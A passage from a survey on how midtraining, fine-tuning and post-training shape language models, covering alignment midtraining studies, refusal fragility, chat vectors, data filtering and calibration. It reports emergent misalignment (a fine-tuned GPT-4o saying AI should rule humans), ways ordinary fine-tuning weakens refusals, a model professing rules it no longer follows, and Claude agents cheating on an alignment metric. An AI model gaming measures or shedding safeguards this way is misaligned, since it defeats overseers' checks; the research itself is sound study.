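where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one or points the opposite way. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, rare features were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them reduced the overlap. If a network has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may therefore overlap with those for unrelated concepts, and suppressing one would disturb the others.

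Simple classifiers applied to the Olmo models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan. Researchers then shifted this activity away from toxicity while the models generated text. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan data produced less toxic text than those trained only on clean text, but toxicity rose again at the highest shares of 4chan data.

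This may explain the odd result, but there are reasons to doubt it. Li and colleagues adjusted the model directly along the direction for toxicity, whereas the post-training that Tice and colleagues used wasn't aimed at the kinds of misalignment they tested. Misalignment documents added late made the finished model more misaligned, so any benefit seems to depend on when the model sees them. The misaligned choices also fell sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that, and with only one run of each model, some of it could be chance.

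### A test with a larger model

Tomek Korbak, who led the 2023 study, later tested the method with colleagues at OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the results for a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the alignment documents that Tice's team had published, another on the same amount of the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers deliberately left safety training out of this post-training.

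On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on alignment documents best and the one trained on misalignment documents worst. All three scored much higher than in the earlier study, and the differences between them were smaller.

The two kinds of documents led to similar scores on seven evaluations of chat behaviour, with two exceptions. The model trained on alignment documents did better in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both document-trained models did at least as well as the third model on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, which may help whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. The models showed no significant difference on average in tests where they worked as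 agents and could cheat on impossible programming tasks or break rules secretly.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | None |
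| Post-training | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before answering | Not trained | Trained, and used in every test |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they tested their models. Both found an effect on the two-option questions, but Tice and colleagues never tested their models as agents because the models were too weak. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The documents seem to have mainly changed how the models answered questions resembling the documents.

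The amount of text is a less likely explanation, since 500 million tokens were enough for the smaller model, though a larger model may need more. Reinforcement learning may well have weakened the effect. Scores on most of the chat evaluations improved during reinforcement learning, even without safety training, and OpenAI found that it had more influence than the documents. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

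### When later training points the other way

Other researchers have since tried different forms of alignment midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the method to a single value, compassion for animals, and compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs on the same subject. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues studied how well the effects survive later training, using models with up to 110 billion weights and up to a billion tokens of midtraining.

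In the main experiments by Baines and colleagues, the model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been midtrained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been midtrained on the cheapest-crew documents.

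The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the midtraining. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. In the opposite experiment, the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The contradictory examples contained only tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 190 million in the midtraining.

The persona selection model would predict something similar, even though this result looks dramatic. Only the 164 contradictory examples gave evidence about which approach the dispatcher followed, because the other 98% were equally likely under either. Suppose midtraining had made a charter-following dispatcher a thousand times as likely as a profit-seeking one, and each contradictory example was twice as likely to come from the profit-seeker. Ten such examples would cancel the advantage, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Midtraining can settle what post-training leaves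 ambiguous, but it seems to offer little protection against post-training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on examples that required five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them. A description apparently isn't enough to make a model apply an unfamiliar rule reliably, although it was enough to make one answer in German as Pangolin.

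The method of post-training also mattered. In another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning followed, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. This fits OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can outweigh midtraining.

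Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, and choosing crews is much simpler than the decisions that matter for safety. AI companies may also have better unpublished methods. But after the 164 contradictory examples, the charter-trained model could recall the rules and expressed agreement with them in conversation about as much as before, even though it had largely stopped following them, which is a problem for anyone checking a model's character.

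## Fine-tuning again: specialised models and what survives in them

Anyone building a specialised model from open weights has to choose whether to start from the base model or the finished assistant. Starting from the base model means redoing the post-training afterwards, usually without the original developer's data. Starting from the assistant avoids that work, but the new training may damage its existing abilities and refusals. The crew-assignment experiments suggest that even a small specialised dataset could have large side effects.

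### Continuing from the base or from the assistant

Specialisation often begins with continued pretraining on text from the new field. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained both the base and the assistant version of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news. They then tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as writing more than 400 words.

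The assistant's score fell from 53.4 to 45.7 after further training on 100 million tokens of news, and to 41.0 after a billion. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 63.8 to 65.5, so it hadn't lost its general knowledge. News articles don't contain requests followed by replies, so training on them probably makes the model more likely to continue a text than to act on an instruction. Jindal and colleagues conclude that developers should continue training the base model and add the assistant's abilities afterwards.

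That advice is usually expensive to follow. Meta used about 10 million human-annotated examples to fine-tune Llama 3 Instruct, and few organisations could collect as many. The base may also be unavailable. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note that some developers withhold base weights for safety reasons. They propose turning the new text into exercises, written as instructions with responses, and training the assistant on them so that it continues to train on the assistant's format while it learns the subject.

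### Replaying old text

Base models also forget during continued pretraining. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some general text with the new material. Even a small share helps, and more varied text helps more. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying one biography of each person led to noticeably less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people, although the amount of text was about the same.

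More replay reduces both forgetting and progress in the new field, so developers normally have to try several proportions. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount during training and replays more text on the subjects that the model is forgetting most. On legal text, the model learned as much as it did with a fixed 10% of replay, but forgot less. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

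Outsiders rarely have a model's original pretraining data. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the same study used NVIDIA's Nemotron data as a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) used text that the model had generated. This eliminated forgetting in a small experiment where the model learned tasks one after another. The model's own text could also replace real pretraining data in more realistic tests.

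Replay can even help the model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that mixing in general web text made a given amount of mathematical text as useful as 1.49 times that amount without replay. The figure was 1.87 for instruction data but only 1.09 for code, perhaps because the general text contained almost no code.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) likewise found that a mix with 20% code was better than switching entirely to code, both for programming and for retaining performance on general text. But the mixed run began training on code after 12.6 billion tokens and the code-only run after 83 billion, so the earlier start may account for part of the benefit. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* supports this reading, since models given specialised text from the start of pretraining kept their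 advantage however much replay the others received.

### Adding the assistant back by subtraction

A developer with the weights of both the original base and its assistant can avoid repeating the post-training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards gives a "task vector" that can be added to other models of the same architecture. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied this to whole assistants. They continued pretraining a base model on text in a new language and then calculated

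$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{specialised}} + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where each θ is the full list of a model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.53 after continued pretraining and 0.48 in the assistant, its new value is 0.53 + 0.48 − 0.50 = 0.51. The sum takes very little computation and needs no post-training data.

The method assumes that the two sets of changes don't interfere much, which is most plausible when both are small and concern different things. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that changes from post-training on very different data were almost at right angles to each other, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it. The models must also have the same architecture and should ideally have the same vocabulary. In practice, they need a common ancestor, because two networks trained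 from different random weights generally store the same ability in different places.

Huang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 scored the resulting models' answers to 80 questions out of ten, and another OpenAI model judged their responses to prompts on sensitive subjects:

| How they made the Chinese assistant | Answer quality | Unsafe replies, insults (%) | Unsafe replies, crime (%) |
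|---|---|---|---|
| Base, continued pretraining, SFT | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 |
| Base, continued pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Base, continued pretraining, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Assistant, continued pretraining, SFT | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

The chat vector evidently carried over some of Meta's safety training, although that training was mostly in English. The model in the last row also kept much of it, so training the assistant further doesn't always destroy its refusals.

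The chat vector worked less well on another Chinese version of Llama. Only 21% of the model's replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Adding only half of the vector fixed the language problem but raised the share of unsafe replies about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. Fine-tuning on Chinese examples first and then adding half the vector solved both problems, but it required the training that the method was meant to avoid.

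Huang and colleagues also report that the chat vector preserved knowledge, citing a smaller model's score on TMMLU+, a Chinese knowledge test, which rose from 25.9% to 26.9%. But guessing among the four options would score 25%, so this test could hardly have detected a loss.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Jindal and colleagues tried the same subtraction on their news model. They trained the base on a billion tokens of news and then added the assistant's changes. The resulting model scored 57.8 on IFEval, higher than the original assistant. The method preserved arithmetic much better than answer format. On GSM8K, the model got 73% of the problems right, compared with 75% for the original assistant. Under a stricter rule that also required the expected answer format, it scored only 49.5%, lower than the 55.4% of the assistant they had trained directly on news.

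Cao and colleagues, at Meta, added the assistant changes from Llama 3 70B to the newer Llama 3.1 70B base. The resulting model reached about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant on average. On the MATH test, it scored 49.8, compared with 50.0 for the old assistant and 66.2 for the new one. The changes, found by subtraction, come from the old post-training, so they don't include whatever Meta improved in the new one.

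They also continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject and then added the assistant changes. Both the 8B and the 70B models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, whereas the ordinary assistants answered none. The 8B model's programming score on HumanEval fell from 69.5 to 60.4, and its score for using software tools fell from 67.9 to 56.5, while the 70B model lost only 1.2 and 4.4 points on the same tests. Each model had learned only one document, so these results provide little evidence of how a large medical or legal corpus would affect a model.

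A developer can also combine two specialisations. Cao and colleagues added the changes from a medical version of Llama 3 8B to the Llama 3.1 base, and the resulting model scored 89.4 on clinical knowledge and 75.4 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. When they instead added half of the medical changes and half of those from the Llama 3.1 assistant, the model scored 85.7 and 82.3. The best proportions depend on whether the user needs more medical knowledge or better instruction following.

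### Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming editor with AI agents, released a specialised model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies that model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

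Cursor chose Kimi after testing candidates on programming knowledge, keeping track of a program's state and predicting the company's own code. It then continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then with sequences of up to 256,000. After a short round of SFT on programming tasks, Cursor trained the model with reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks, giving it the same tools it would have in the company's editor.

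Cursor tested whether continued pretraining was worthwhile by giving a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The models that predicted code better after SFT also got higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Cursor compared only three checkpoints, but the result agrees with NVIDIA's finding that bits per byte can predict which base model will make the better agent.

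| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The gain is by far the largest on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it almost disappears with Moonshot's figure. Some of the improvement is therefore probably a better fit to Cursor's tools and typical requests. That is a legitimate purpose of a specialised model, but it doesn't mean Composer 2 is that much better at programming in general.

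Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing to specialise the model as Moonshot had used to make the base. For Olmo 3, by contrast, the base took most of the training time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5.

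Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, but Moonshot also uses that name for a finished assistant, and Cursor's description of its continued pretraining doesn't specify which checkpoint it used. The case therefore doesn't show whether a specialised model should start from a base model or an assistant, or what happened to any refusals Moonshot had trained into the model. The behaviour tests Cursor lists cover things like code quality and whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question.

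### Why refusals are easy to weaken

Fine-tuning can weaken an assistant's refusals even when none of the new examples is harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Deliberately harmful examples did more damage, but ordinary instruction data was enough to make models comply with some requests they had previously refused. A company that fine-tunes an assistant for customer service may therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

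Qi and colleagues offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the token probabilities of aligned models and their bases on responses to harmful requests. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens, where a refusal usually begins, and much less after that. Safety training had mainly made the models likely to begin with a refusal, and a response that begins that way rarely goes on to give dangerous instructions.

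This makes refusals depend on the first few tokens of the response. Fine-tuning on direct, helpful answers makes direct openings more likely in general, and this can partly carry over to requests the model should refuse. The researchers found that safety was more durable when training also taught models to return to a refusal partway through a response, or when fine-tuning limited changes to the first tokens. Neither measure makes a model secure against someone determined to remove its refusals.

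### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* for a more general cause, which they call elasticity. In their account, a model tends to keep the behaviour it learned in pretraining (resistance), and an aligned model quickly returns to that behaviour when further training disturbs its alignment (rebound).

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best overall by fitting the largest one closely. Let D₁ be a large pretraining dataset, D₂ a small alignment dataset and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows,

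$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, adjusted to make them comparable, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant limits". If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, new data therefore damages the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

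The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. In real training the order has a large effect, which is why even a small amount of post-training can change a model's behaviour. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. The theorem gives a reason to expect fragility, but the factor of 1,000 is not a prediction for any actual model.

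Their first experiment tested resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved checkpoints along the way. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 compared with 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean only that the earlier checkpoint's responses were more predictable, so this is weak evidence that the models were being drawn back towards pretraining.

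The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positive text at first, but became less positive faster once the negative training began, before the decline slowed. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations. They attribute the fast decline to rebound and the later levelling-off to resistance, because by then the model was close to its pretrained behaviour.

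Both effects grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints taken at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same pattern as pretraining increased.

Both results have other possible explanations. Larger models usually learn more from a few examples, so they may have learned the negative examples faster. TinyLlama has only about 1.1 billion weights, and its checkpoints are around the point where overtraining made OLMo-1B more fragile, so overtraining may have made TinyLlama more fragile too. A stronger test would use new data unrelated to the trained behaviour, because a model that moves towards negative reviews after training on negative reviews may not be returning to its earlier behaviour.

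### Small changes to the weights

Fragility may also result from how little post-training changes a model's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably. These were spread across nearly all the model's matrices, and training only them from the start produced almost the same final model. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed most of the weights.

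Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on responses close to those it already gives, so it needs few corrections. Rounding may contribute too. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. Cursor's experience fits this finding. It had to send new weights to its servers after every step of reinforcement learning, and the compressed differences were only a few gigabytes, whereas a full copy of the model at 16 bits per weight would take about two terabytes.

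Most of the base model's weights are still in place, but this doesn't make the effects of the training small or easy to undo. In a model with 8 billion weights, 5% is 400 million, and changing a few of them can affect every response. The changes to each matrix were also nearly full rank, meaning that they went in almost every independent direction, so no small adapter could exactly cancel them.

Anyone with both sets of weights can recover the base exactly by subtraction, whether training changed 5% of the weights or all of them. Someone with only the finished model doesn't know which weights changed or their original values. Fine-tuning can reverse a behaviour without restoring those values, and how much data that takes is a separate question. Supervised safety training changes far more weights than reinforcement learning, yet later fine-tuning can still weaken it.

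### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also add bad behaviour that nobody trained for. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. None of the examples referred to ethics or AI. On a set of open questions chosen by the team, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

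Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that was requested for a computer security class. Most of the open models that the team tested gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o did.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether the new training had merely erased the assistant's alignment training and exposed the base model underneath. They fine-tuned a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. This model had no assistant training to erase, but it too gave misaligned answers, and more often than the same base trained on the classroom version. Because the fine-tuned base tended to write code whatever it was asked, the team had to place its questions inside a programming template, so its rates of misaligned answers aren't comparable with GPT-4o's.

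The experiment shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require starting from an aligned assistant. The result fits the persona selection model, since a base model can already produce malicious characters. The effect differs from elasticity, in which the model returns to its most common pretrained behaviour. Most pretraining text doesn't call for enslaving humanity, so a return to pretrained behaviour alone would not produce these answers so often.

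### Leaving knowledge out of the base

If later training can easily weaken refusals, a developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as a possible but costly response to elasticity. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.

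The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without a filter on the data. The filter first flagged documents containing certain technical terms, then used a trained classifier to examine them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the dangerous knowledge, but the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

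The main test was whether further training could restore what the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to undo the refusals. Fine-tuning a filtered model has to teach it the subject, and an attacker first has to find suitable text.

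The protection fails when a user or a search tool supplies the dangerous material in the prompt. A filtered model could still understand and use it, because the model had kept its general ability to read and reason about biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Experiments at this size also can't rule out that a larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science that the filter leaves in.

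Filtering pretraining data is better suited to removing a body of facts than a disposition. A developer can remove documents about a particular pathogen, but deceit and cruelty appear throughout novels, history and news. Filtering must also happen before pretraining, so a company that specialises someone else's base model has to accept whatever knowledge the original developer left in it.

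## What alignment researchers use base models for

The data-filtering experiment required base models trained from scratch, which few research groups can afford. Most alignment researchers use published base models instead. They compare a base model with the assistant made from it to see what post-training changed. They start experiments from base models because developers haven't yet trained these to give the answers people prefer. They also test copies saved at successive stages of training to find out when a behaviour began.

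### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for human participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested which models suit this role. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, the person sees strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and presses one key for English words and another for the rest.

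A model reads the transcript and is scored by its average loss on the person's actual responses. The best model, base Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%. The researchers compared each base model with its derivatives using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap (d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention even 0.2 counts as a small effect, so these differences are consistent but slight. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

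Binz and colleagues also checked how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's, because scoring the continuation of a text could favour base models. A post-trained model that concentrates its probability on one answer scores badly whenever a person chooses something else, even if it has correctly identified the most common choice. Post-trained models did worse on the second measure too, so post-training had changed their predictions as well as making them more certain. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. People reason with shortcuts that lead to predictable mistakes, and training a model to answer correctly probably removes those mistakes from its predictions.

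Post-training need not have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same data, predicted people's behaviour in held-out experiments better than its base model did (d = 0.28). Giving a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models which of two things, such as a lion and a banjo, was more similar to a third. From 35,000 answers per model, they built a map of 128 concepts and compared it with a map built from people's judgements. The instruction-tuned models' maps were closer to the human one. But this test requires a model to answer questions, and a base model that answers inconsistently will produce a noisier map even if it represents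 the concepts just as well. A base model is probably still the better starting point for predicting what participants will do.

### Variety and originality

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks where a good answer has to be unpredictable. They asked the Llama 3.1 base models and four post-trained versions of each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' choices were fairly even, with a mild preference for 7. The post-trained versions strongly preferred 7, as people do, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. In lists of ten numbers, the base models most often had three repeats, as a truly random process does, while the post-trained models most often had none.

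People also judged four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its derivatives. In all four contests, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but not the one judged most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). If this holds more widely, training on people's preferences would favour pleasant poems over original ones, although four contests of 15 poems each are a small sample.

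Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a more favourable explanation for the loss of variety reported in earlier work. They put 434 short, contentious questions to Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and sampled five answers to each. The chat model's answers shared about twice as much vocabulary with one another as the base model's did, but they were about 11 times as long. The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, they looked at what the base model mentioned and the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated most of the base answers with such content as unhelpful. On this account, much of the lost variety was unhelpful content, and much of the rest was combined into single, fuller answers.

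The base model could also imitate the chat model closely when its prompt contained examples and hints about the content. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, though the hints gave away part of the answer.

The explanation fits questions where one long answer can cover several views. It can't account for the random numbers, because a model that must name one number can't combine several. The same problem arises when a researcher wants a model to simulate a thousand different survey respondents who each give one answer.

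### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The N predictions are grouped into M bins by confidence. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are correct and conf is the average confidence. If a bin holds 100 answers given with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, its error is 20 percentage points, weighted by the bin's share of the N predictions.

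Earlier studies had found that post-training makes calibration worse, but they had tested post-trained models only in the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two influences by also giving the post-trained models the base model's plain prompt. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

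| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training itself added 13 points on average and the chat format added fewer than three, while accuracy rose slightly. Part of the problem is that models are too confident in their own answers. On every measure, a model's confidence in an answer was higher by about 16 points or more when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own rather than the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy partial remedy.

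*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three models from one lineage, all based on Mistral 7B. The base model and the version after SFT were fairly well calibrated, while the version after DPO was much worse. The study's explanation is the loss. Pretraining and SFT both use the logarithmic loss, which is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it by giving each answer its true probability. If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it q, the expected loss is

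$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q = p. DPO's loss has no such property. It falls whenever the gap between the better and the worse response widens, however confident the model already is.

Scoring rules may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

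There is now strong evidence from several model families that post-training harms calibration on short factual questions. The evidence that preference training is responsible is weaker because most of it comes from one lineage. Base models are also well calibrated only in a limited sense. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage, their errors ranged from 17 to 52 points. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models became underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

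### Experiments that a finished assistant would spoil

Researchers can use a base model to test whether a new method makes a model truthful without human help. If they test the method on a finished assistant and it works, the truthfulness may have come from the human labels its developer used in post-training. The assistant may also refuse some questions or answer as its persona would. A base model avoids these problems because it hasn't been post-trained, but it still has everything it learned from human writing.

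Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalisation need such a starting point. They ask how people could supervise a model that is better than they are at the task, and use a weak model in place of the people. Burns and colleagues introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
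2. Have the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the copy, a PGR of 0.6. A student that only imitated its teacher would have a PGR of 0. To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their language tasks.

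Recent work has mostly looked for better methods within this set-up. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the student was the base version of Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a much smaller Qwen chat model. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes cheated on the measure in ways it hadn't foreseen. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production, so a method that nearly closes the gap for one small base model may do little for a large one.

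The analogy with supervising superhuman models also has a weakness. When its teacher is wrong, the student can draw on the many examples in its pretraining text of people doing the tasks in these tests. A superhuman model would have no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

### Eliciting answers without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels support one another. The score for a set of labelled examples D is

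$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from its example xᵢ and all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the model could get a high score by labelling every statement true.

One illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The contradiction rule requires exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be labelled true, which still allows four sets of labels. The set that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable to a model that has learned what people mean by "harmless".

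Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
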